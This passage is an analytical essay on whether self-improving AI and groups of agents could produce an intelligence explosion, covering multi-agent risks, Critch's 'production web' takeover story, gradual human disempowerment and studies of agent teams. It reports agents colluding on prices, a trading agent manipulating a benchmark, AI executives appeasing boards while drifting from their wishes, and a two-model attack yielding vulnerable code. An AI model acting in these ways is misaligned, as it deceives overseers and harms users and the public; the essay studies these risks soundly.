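The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce an explosion. If the required strength is 1, the present loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. The low end of Forethought's range for r with a fixed stock of chips is 0.5. These figures come from different models and may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

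In his second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) considers whether running millions or billions of agents would help. He defines speed as solving the same problems sooner and intelligence as solving harder problems. He finds that more agents add a good deal of speed but much less intelligence. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop.

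Naam compares these results with the assumptions in models that predict an explosion. He scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one. With a billion agents, the assumed gain is orders of magnitude larger than the gain he extrapolates from the experiments.

Nobody has run a billion agents on one problem, and the extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Two simple curves, neither of them Naam's, illustrate this. If every tenfold increase in agents adds one unit of ability, 100 agents gain 2 units and a billion gain 9. If ability grows with the square root of the number of agents, 100 agents gain about 4 units and a billion gain about 15,000. Researchers testing 100 agents would have to reliably distinguish a gain of 2 units from a gain of 4 before they could tell which curve applies. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like.

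Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence also matters less for the feedback claim than it seems to. A group that makes the same discoveries sooner still produces the next model sooner. The feedback loop would stall only if AI research depended on discoveries that no number of present agents could make. Naam suspects it might, because self-improvement may require repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and he considers this the harder question.

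The blogger Noah Smith, who published both essays, mentions a possible counterexample in his introduction to the second. OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. This shows that a swarm can take part in a breakthrough, but to credit the swarm's size, one would also need to know how a smaller group would have done with the same computing power.

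### OpenAI's figures

According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the extra tokens were the only cause of the extra experiments, each doubling of tokens would have produced about 7% more experiments.

The figures come from OpenAI's account of how its own staff use agents. The text of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states neither ratio, though it supports the general contrast. The median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates how fast this spending has recently grown. Seven monthly doublings make a 128-fold increase, so a figure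 of 124 is plausible, but it partly reflects how little OpenAI's researchers used agents at first.

The experiments are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per "active experimenter" reached a record in August. Someone who ran no experiments before and now runs a few with an agent's help could lower that average while adding to the total. But OpenAI says its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase. A count of experiments also doesn't show whether researchers chose better ones. The 1.6 is therefore a poor measure of research progress and could be too low or too high.

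Human supervision explains some of the disappointing return. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were together doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Yet in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

Newer figures show the same unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They do well at checking training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models). OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks, much as Amdahl's law would suggest.

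All this is good evidence that agents add less than their token counts imply while people still do part of the work, but weaker evidence about what happens after full automation, which is what Forethought models. Naam replies, correctly, that diminishing returns would remain even if autonomous AIs did all the research and coding. But the growth model already includes diminishing returns, so the disagreement is about how steep they are.

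*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, has a similar weakness. It predicts friction in the self-improvement loop and revives the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress towards understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Forethought's exponent β already represents this increasing difficulty. The essay's more distinctive prediction, that loss and repetition will increase as developers use more agents, is closer to Trammell's ceiling.

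Naam's September essay has a section called "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration". Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. This weakens that part of his case but doesn't refute his estimate, because a single increase in pace is compatible with a weak loop. He has promised to revise his view as evidence comes in. A breakthrough in how well agents divide hard problems would count against it, although he thinks the structure of machine-learning problems may not allow one. He also made predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a natural experiment that could change his mind.

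### Civilisation as a self-improving collective

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that no human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Machines are the work of a whole civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, which uses its inventions to make more inventions. In Chollet's view, civilisation is therefore already a self-improving intelligence, and it hasn't exploded. He thought science had progressed at a roughly steady pace even though the resources put into it had grown exponentially. He attributed this to bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the surrounding world, and expected self-improving AI to face the same obstacles.

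Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* also describes culture as recursively self-improving, but with exponential growth. Its examples are the power-to-weight ratio of engines over 300 years and Moore's law for computer chips. It compares this growth to reinvesting money at a constant rate of interest. Neither account describes an explosion, and they differ partly because Chollet was judging how much science advances, while the Foresight Institute was measuring how well machines perform.

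The longer record gives less reason to expect steady growth. Robin Hanson estimates that world economic growth sped up sharply when farming began and again with industrialisation. People living long before either change could have looked back over many generations of steady growth and wrongly concluded that the rate would never change.

The two loops also differ in how better technology affects the number of researchers. A scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and people in rich countries do not respond to better technology by having proportionally more children, so civilisation's research effort doesn't double whenever its technology does. When AI researchers run on chips, more efficient software can increase their number immediately. In the growth model, this link from better technology to more researchers makes an explosion possible, and it has been largely absent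 from recent human history.

Chollet's example shows that a collective can improve itself for centuries without an intelligence explosion, so the existence of a self-improving society is not enough to infer one. But the example is a fair test of automated AI research only to the extent that something other than a shortage of trained people limits civilisation's progress. One such limit is the time that experiments take, which would affect AI researchers too.

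### How agents might escape these limits

AI systems that do research should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. According to Trammell, new copies can start with the same parameters and background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects a large but limited one-time jump in how many can work together.

*we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that developers can apply any fine-tune (extra training for a particular purpose) to every copy of a model. A commenter doubts that separate fine-tunes can be combined, because training a model on one task makes it slightly worse at others. A company therefore probably couldn't merge a million copies, each with a different speciality, into one model with all the specialities. The commenter also questions whether copies would always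 understand one another's text, and gives the example of sometimes being unable to understand their own code the morning after writing it.

Developers can also train agents to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, predicted that models would learn to choose how many helpers to use and how to split a task, choices that engineers at the time often fixed in prompts. Ho and Denain cite Anthropic's research tool, in which parallel work cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. By Amdahl's formula, a tenfold speed-up means that at most a tenth of that work was sequential. They acknowledge that large gains are limited to tasks whose parts need little shared context, but believe that most economically important tasks fit this description. Searching for information certainly does, but inventing a better training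 method may not.

To reduce shared errors, developers could train agents to differ. Trammell thinks AI teams should eventually become more cognitively diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much more malleable than brains. Agents save time by exchanging all their results, but if they also adopt one another's assumptions, their errors become more correlated. Developers would want agents to share evidence while still disagreeing about what to try next.

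The most convincing reply is that each agent is also getting better. A researcher with good judgement may need only one experiment to find what another finds in five, which shortens the sequential part of the work. In the 100-hour job, cutting that part from 5 hours to 1 would let 10,000 agents finish almost 100 times as fast as one of the original agents. Trammell lists better "research taste" among the ways automation could speed up research without relying on more agents. Smith likewise isn't sure how much Naam's argument about swarms matters when the models are improving so steadily.

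If this reply is right, an explosion may be coming, and the sceptics would be wrong about the singularity. They would still be largely right about extra agents, because the size of the group would not be the main cause of the explosion.

### An experiment on the number of agents

According to Trammell, researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient. Researchers would measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period and find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in one another's way. They would then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changed.

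The experiment would have to separate the progress lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. A large group may slow down because it has already found the easy improvements. One way would be to compare 100 agents working for one day with 10 agents working for ten days, with the same number of chips per agent. Both groups would then use the same total effort and computation. If the smaller group got further, the difference would show how much progress was lost by working in parallel.

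Trammell's underlying paper also suggests studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If most of these improvements work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If each depends heavily on earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order, and a million agents might not have found them much sooner than a hundred would have.

Which of the three cases holds depends on how quickly the number of agents that can usefully work together grows, so finding that today's limit is, say, 200 would not be enough to tell. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several generations of models and coordination tools, then compare the growth of this limit with the growth in the number of agents a company can afford to run.

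## The view that interacting agents are dangerous without a singularity

Even if the sceptics are right that adding agents brings no intelligence explosion, groups of agents could still do serious harm. Runaway prices like those of the two booksellers occurred in 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. The incident was harmless, but trading programs also react to one another in financial markets, where mistakes cost more.

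*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a broad account of the dangers of interacting agents, with contributions from more than forty researchers. It leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way from a single system. The account doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and only a small part requires groups to be more capable than their members.

### Three ways for a group to fail

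A group of agents can fail by not cooperating when people want them to, or by cooperating when people want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues divide the first kind of failure in two, depending on whether the agents have the same goal.

If they do, the failure is miscoordination. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, then had them make way for emergency vehicles. American drivers pull over to the right and Indian drivers to the left, and the copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in only 2. Each trained copy might have driven well in its own country. The experiment is rather artificial, since the training created the conflict, but it shows that two agents can each pass a test and still fail together.

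Conflict is failure among agents with partly different goals. It includes any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other, so agents can be in conflict without being hostile. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same incentive to take too much.

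Collusion is cooperation that harms the people the agents serve or third parties. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Whether agents built on language models also collude is a separate dispute.

Progress in AI won't automatically make groups of agents safer. Better models should reduce miscoordination, because agents with a common goal can tell one another their plans. But conflict and collusion could get worse, since a more capable agent may be better at gaining an advantage for its owner or at hiding a deal.

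### What makes these failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors. Most can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents gain by hiding or distorting what they know | A trading agent that had learned to maximise profit manipulated a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Errors spread from agent to agent | GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, and correct answers to questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% by the eighth version |
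| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad habits | When agents could inherit successful strategies, groups of Claude agents kept cooperating, but cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions feed on one another | US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in 2010, and trading algorithms made the crash worse |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss good deals because nobody trusts them, or bind themselves to disastrous ones | The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated |
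| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Hypothetically, moderation bots that each try to increase engagement could together shift users' politics |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine agents, or use one to infect others | A safe but capable model and an unsafe weaker one together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for either alone |

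Few of these cases involve emergence in Bedau's strict sense. If the eight rewrites of the news articles did equal damage, each lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers. A person who checked one rewrite might have found it acceptable, but anyone who knew the 6% figure could have predicted the combined effect of all eight. In the security case, the attacker gave the difficult but harmless-looking work to the strong model and the openly harmful work to the weak one. Hammond and colleagues call this an accumulation of abilities and distinguish it from emergence.

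Emergent agency is the most speculative item on the list and the only one without a case study. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. Most of their other warnings would still apply if emergent agency never appeared.

Errors shared by copies of one model are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that a human supervisor sees only several confident answers that agree.

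### A race in which every agent obeys

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough, because owners have different interests. Two firms in a race, for example, each want to win.

Suppose two firms, North and South, sell bookkeeping by AI agents. Each earns €6 million a year if both test their agents before every update. A firm that skips the tests can release updates sooner and take €3 million of business from a rival that still tests. But its agents make more errors, which put customers off automated bookkeeping and cost each firm €2 million. If both skip the tests, neither takes business from the other, and each loses €4 million from the errors. The table gives annual profits in millions of euros, with North's first.

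| | South tests | South skips |
|---|---|---|
| **North tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **North skips** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

North and South each earn €1 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other firm does. Each firm's agents report this honestly, its owner tells them to skip the tests, and they obey. But each firm's decision to skip costs its rival €5 million, so each ends up with €2 million instead of the €6 million it would have earned if both had tested.

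This loss results from ordinary competition. It is a property of the pair and comes from their interaction, but it is resultant in Bedau's sense because anyone can work it out from the payoffs. Two firms staffed entirely by people would face the same problem.

Emergence in the stricter sense could arise if the two firms' untested agents dealt with each other. They might accept each other's invoices without checking them and pass errors back and forth in ways nobody could predict without running both systems. Suppose this raised the cost of errors for each firm from €4 million to €9 million when both skipped testing. Each would then lose €3 million a year, and testing either firm's agents alone would not have revealed the danger.

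If the owners did foresee this extra damage, however, they would have a reason to avoid it, because a firm that kept testing while its rival skipped it would earn €1 million instead of losing €3 million. Foresight can reduce the emergent part of the loss, but by itself it does little about the competitive part, which both owners already understand.

That part requires different payoffs or an agreement that both firms keep. A fine of €2 million for skipping would make testing the better choice for both firms. They might also keep an agreement to test without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. A firm that broke the agreement would gain €1 million in the first year, then lose €4 million in every year that its rival retaliated by skipping too. This works only if each firm can see whether the other is testing. Sellers who want to keep prices high need the same ability to keep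 agreements, so people would have to allow some kinds of cooperation between agents and prevent others.

### An economy that runs without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His harmless example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives even though different people may lead at different times.

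In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they can make deals faster than companies run by people, and eventually this "production web" no longer needs anything from outside. One company develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers.

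People get cheap goods and generous severance payments, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

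In one of Critch's variations on the story, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Governments demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business until the others relax theirs. Competition to produce more leads to the same end each time. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch comments on the idea, argues that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

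Competition explains most of this scenario. The self-sufficient network is more plausibly emergent, since no company planned it or could sustain it alone. Critch recommends giving individual agents strong preferences against harming people, but also reducing competitive pressure and creating better ways for companies to cooperate.

The different versions of the story help explain the idea but aren't independent evidence for it, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. One admiring reviewer also thought they portrayed the economy as too efficient. Large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods, and customers may object to new ones. This could slow the process considerably, perhaps enough to give governments time to intervene.

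### Would aligned agents prevent this?

In the discussion of the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story hides an ordinary alignment failure. He saw no clear reason why a company would stop giving its shareholders what they want if its AI served them. An aligned AI chief executive, he argued, would tell the board where things were heading and ask it to help reach an agreement with other companies.

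He also thought competition would be too weak to force this outcome. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of her income while everyone else reinvests 99%. Christiano estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his argument slightly stronger. She would still be thousands of times richer than before and could easily pay for food and clean water.

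Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that a few governments control much of the world's economy and military power. They have regulated companies and invaded countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. He expected these governments to act if honest AI advisers told their leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die.

Critch replied that boards would tell their AI chief executives to stop consulting them. Regular meetings keep a company's decisions close to what its board wants, but they slow the company down. As with tests in the bookkeepers' race, every board might prefer that all companies held these meetings, but none wants its company to be the only one that does.

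Christiano would call such a chief executive misaligned, because it keeps the board content while drifting from what the board really wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls will accumulate. If a company kept 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps, almost none would be left. But this calculation assumes that the shortfalls all push in the same direction and that nobody corrects them, which is a lot to assume if the owners can still see the results.

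Christiano seems to be right about extinction, provided that AI advisers are honest and forecast well. A danger that large gives everyone a reason to make a deal, and the few governments Shulman describes may be able to enforce one. Critch's reply is more convincing for smaller harms that thousands of firms cause together. The bookkeepers' agents can explain the race perfectly and still be unable to stop it, because neither firm can make the other keep an agreement. Christiano accepts that an aligned agent won't automatically be good at bargaining. Obstacles such as antitrust law, which Critch mentions, may also prevent companies from making the agreement they need.

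AI companies face a version of this problem, and Critch gives their race to cut safety standards as an example of his processes. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed a slowdown or common limits in 2026, so they evidently saw the danger, but neither proposal binds a competitor.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Shulman's argument relies on governments still having a reason to protect people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this reason could weaken. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and perhaps even more because institutions need people to do the work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever been able to do without human workers.

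In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, less money would go to workers by default, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

States also depend on their citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. Suppose taxes on wages provide €80 of every €100 a government spends. A government that provokes a general strike risks losing most of its income. If AI companies provide the money instead and taxes on wages bring in only €5, the strike is a much smaller threat. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can therefore be less responsive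 to their citizens.

They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after it stopped benefiting any human community.

Fixing one institution could weaken another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. This would protect their incomes but make them dependent on a government that needed them less and less. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and the public who might otherwise restrain them.

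None of this requires an AI system to disobey its owner or seek power. People might become much richer than they are now and still lose most of their influence. In a worse case, they might be unable to afford land and energy because companies run by AI could outbid them.

The comparison with oil states supports this argument but also shows its limits. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, yet politicians are careful not to upset them. So laws and voting rights can outlast the need for someone's labour, at least while other citizens still work and the police and army are still made up of people. Neither example settles the question, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which those conditions would no longer hold.

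People could also live on shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough, citing the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite starting out rich. But the landowners kept some of their property, so their example is better evidence that shareholders would lose influence than that they would become poor.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They also want research on how to keep whole societies of people and AI systems aligned with human interests. But they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Governments are in the same position as the two bookkeeping firms, because a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

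*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Gradual disempowerment does not need an intelligence explosion, but it does need AI that can replace people in almost every role. If progress stopped while a tenth of essential work still required people, they would keep some bargaining power. People losing their jobs might also use their votes to interrupt progress before AI could replace almost everyone.

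However, partial automation could be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall could act too late. The share of important decisions that people still make might give an earlier warning. At OpenAI, for instance, agents already do much of the work but very little of the high-level planning.

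### What an intelligence explosion would change

An intelligence explosion would make these dangers develop faster and harder to reverse, but it would not change their basic causes. For example, the two bookkeeping firms would still gain by skipping tests, but they might update their agents many times before a regulator could respond.

Critch also describes a fast version of the production web. In this version, automated organisations that negotiate deals have arrangements with almost every major company after 150 days, and in the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories. Competition drives events much as it does in the slow versions, but people have less time to notice and organise. Critch argues that a slower war likewise leaves more chances for someone to propose peace.

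Keeping people in charge helps less when they have less time to decide. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust it.

Speed also makes changes harder to reverse. An exchange can halt trading for a few minutes during a crash, but a country can't quickly replace accountants and engineers it has stopped training. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in human skills once they think AI will take over the work, so some of those skills could be lost before AI is ready to do it.

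An intelligence explosion could also change who is competing. If one company got far enough ahead to end the race, the main danger would again be the one Good described, that a single very powerful system might not be docile. If AI instead allowed small companies or countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them, many more parties would have to agree to any limits. Shulman acknowledged that his argument might not hold in that case.

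## Do groups of agents solve problems that one agent cannot?

The social view and the patchwork hypothesis both assume that groups of agents can do more than their members. In many experiments, teams of agents do score higher than single agents on the same test, but a team's score may come from one strong member or from the extra computing power the team uses.

### What would count as evidence

A group shows a collective ability only if it beats its best member. Suppose five agents answer questions about the hospital's contracts. Working alone, they get 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 80% right, and as a group they get 70% right. The group beats its members' average of 54%, but the hospital would do better to use the best agent alone.

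A group also has to beat one agent with the same computing budget. Twenty agents use roughly twenty times as much computing power as one. If each has a 10% chance of solving a problem and they work independently, without communicating, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. One agent that started afresh twenty times would do just as well. A team of twenty that communicated and solved 80% of such problems would therefore do eight times as well as a single agent making one attempt, but worse than twenty independent attempts.

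The 88% figure holds only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the right answer. Choosing one of the twenty answers at random lowers the chance to 10%. The figure also requires the 10% chance to apply to every problem. If a model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, its average is also 10%, but twenty attempts solve no more problems than one. Copies of one model tend to share errors, so real results probably fall between 10% and 88%.

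In a fair comparison, the single agent gets the same tools and budget as the group and can use the budget in any way, such as thinking for longer, checking its work, starting again or arguing with itself, as reasoning models seem to do. The result can depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens, money or hours. With equal tokens, a group usually finishes sooner, so it may solve a problem within a deadline that a single agent would miss.

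### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this kind of comparison across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. (This is a different group of researchers from the Kim and colleagues who studied debate inside a single model.) They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are all well behind today's leading models. They compared a single agent with four designs for teams of up to four:

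- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the work, checks it and combines it.
- Decentralised: the agents debate for several rounds and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator runs the team, but workers can also message one another.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each set of tasks and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst team designs.

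| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
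| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The effect depends almost entirely on the task, so a developer can learn very little from the average.

The agents' logs show the reasons for the two extremes. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless, since the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, and the messages used up tokens that the third agent needed. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do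 these one after another and ran out of budget before it had looked at enough.

Of the six sets of tasks, fixing software and working at the command line are closest to AI research, and the command-line set includes training machine-learning models. Teams gained almost nothing on either. This counts slightly against the idea that an intelligence explosion will come from teamwork, though each of these scores rests on only 20 tasks and the models are old.

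Kim and colleagues regard "capability saturation" as their most robust result, meaning that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the two software-related sets. But their statistical case for it is weaker than they suggest. In their strictest checks, the coefficient for the rule itself, which measures how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves, is not statistically significant. The coefficient that remains significant shows only that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. The office tasks are also an exception to the rule, since debating teams did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. If the rule is roughly right, though, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve.

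### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification figures did not by themselves predict which teams would succeed once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

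The ranking still makes sense, because one agent's mistake goes straight into the combined result if nobody compares the answers, whereas an orchestrator might catch it. Orchestrators were particularly good at preventing omissions, where an agent fails to use something it has already established. Their rate was between 16% and 25% for single agents and 8% for centralised teams. But more channels of communication also create more opportunities for failures such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred at a rate of 2% in centralised teams and 12% in hybrid ones.

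Adding members brought diminishing returns quite early. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven members, and centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though a larger team might still build a better application.

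The budgets in the main study may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. Overall, centralised teams succeeded almost exactly as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%), but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Both results can be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the matched budget left out messages. If so, the teams' losses are even stronger evidence against them, and extra computing power may explain part of their gain in financial analysis.

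### What a message leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. When both had the same budget of thinking tokens, the single agents did as well or better. They also found that the budget controls in some commercial systems, particularly Gemini 2.5, can make teams look better than they are. They think that unequal computing power and the way models handle long texts explain many of the advantages that earlier researchers reported for teams.

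Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality from information theory. If a report Y depends only on a source X, and a conclusion Z depends only on Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose one of the hospital's workers reports that a contract allows price rises but leaves out that the clause expired in March. However clever the orchestrator is, it can't recover the date from the report. A single agent that read the contract itself still has the date in front of it.

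This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read, which real models don't. An agent that reads 600 contracts in a row may also overlook the date. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams become competitive when a single agent starts to lose track of its material. So the inequality is a good reason to prefer one agent for ten contracts, but a much weaker one for 600.

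*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tries to bring the two sides together in one model. Each step of a task is a call to a language model, and its chance of failure depends on how much text the model has to attend to and how much thinking it may do. Splitting up a task shortens the text but adds handoffs. In support of splitting, the paper cites researchers who completed a million-step task without a mistake by treating each step as a separate subtask. An agent that averaged one mistake every 10,000 steps would have almost no chance of completing a million without one. But an ordinary program could make the same calls to a single model one after another, so the result shows the value of small steps with short instructions and is little evidence that having many agents helps.

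The paper also compares one agent that thinks for longer with many that try in parallel. Suppose a single attempt fails 20% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that all the attempts share. More attempts can push the failure rate down towards 2% but no lower. Enough parallel attempts will therefore beat a single agent whose failure rate stays at 5% however long it thinks, but not one that can reach 1%. Neither approach is better in general, because better reasoning lowers the failure rate a single agent can reach, and more varied agents lower the rate a group can reach.

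### Agents that depend on one another

Riedl designed a test to measure whether a team's members interact in a way that makes them more than a collection of individuals, which none of these comparisons measures. In his game, each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

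Agents do worse in the game when they think alike. If ten agents always name the same number as each other, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 104 and instead keep swinging between 100 and 110. To reach the target, some agents have to keep their numbers while others change theirs.

One of Riedl's measures is the score

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + I(X₂ now; V next) + …]

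where V is the group's total error and X₁, X₂ and so on are the agents' individual guesses. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than all the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. The basic idea is that a pair can carry information that neither member has. If two people each toss a coin, one coin reveals nothing about whether the two match, but both together settle it. Overlap between the agents can hide this effect by making the score negative, so Riedl also tested pairs and trios, and he compared the results with scrambled records to rule out chance.

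Even groups without special instructions showed this kind of structure, but it did little to improve their performance. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a later discussion of the experiment, stresses that performance improved only when the agents both took different roles and worked towards the same goal.

Riedl says he did not test whether a group beats a single agent, and in this game it almost certainly wouldn't. An agent that could name the total by itself would find any number up to 1,000 within ten guesses by halving the range each time. The game is difficult only because a group has to play it. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 would have little more than a third of the odds of a group of three. Riedl's measure therefore detects coordination, which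 a group needs to outperform its members, but the experiment does not show a group outperforming them.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

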